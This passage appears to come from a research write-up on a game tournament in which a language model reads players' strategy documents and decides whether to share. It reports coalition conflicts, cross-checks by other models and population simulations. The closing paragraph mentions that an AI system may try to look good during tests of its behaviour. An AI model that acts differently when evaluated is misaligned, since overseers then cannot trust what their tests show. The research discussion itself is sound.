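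Players that read each other correctly did not always cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous to discourage players from supporting exploiters, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, but their rules conflict over how to treat Generous, so they took from each other every time they met. Together they scored about 5.5 points less over their two rounds than they would have by sharing.

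When two Mirrors meet, each will share if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. The language model chose sharing, partly because strategies based on reciprocity usually start by cooperating. The documents alone allowed either outcome, so sharing depended on the reader choosing the friendlier interpretation.

Glass checked the decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The disagreements were over fine distinctions, but they could have changed the ranking. One was over whether Anti-exploiter supported exploiters, in which case Cooperation coalition should punish it. In the main results, Cooperation coalition took from Anti-exploiter. If it had shared instead, and nothing else had changed, Anti-exploiter would have gained 3.43 points and risen from a tie for fifth to a tie with Mirror for first.

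A player has a strong reason to write a clear strategy, because it loses five times as much when a dictator wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with someone else. This ratio comes from the payoffs, and Glass did not test it by making some documents harder to read.

The advantage of cooperating also depends on the payoffs. Glass modelled a population in which successful strategies become more common, and varied how much half the units were worth relative to all of them. Selfish took over when half was worth less than 50% of the whole, and strategies that shared conditionally did best above that point. In the original game, half is worth 84% of the whole. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended up with equal numbers of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a similar strategy called Conditional cooperator. In the other 20%, Generous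 survived because Chivalry did well enough to protect it.

Stated plans are also reliable in the tournament, since the language model does what the dictator's document says and no player can publish one strategy and follow another. With real agents, the reader would have to check whether the document matched the behaviour. Glass suggests testing the system's behaviour and examining its internal workings, but warns that the system may be trying to look good in those tests.
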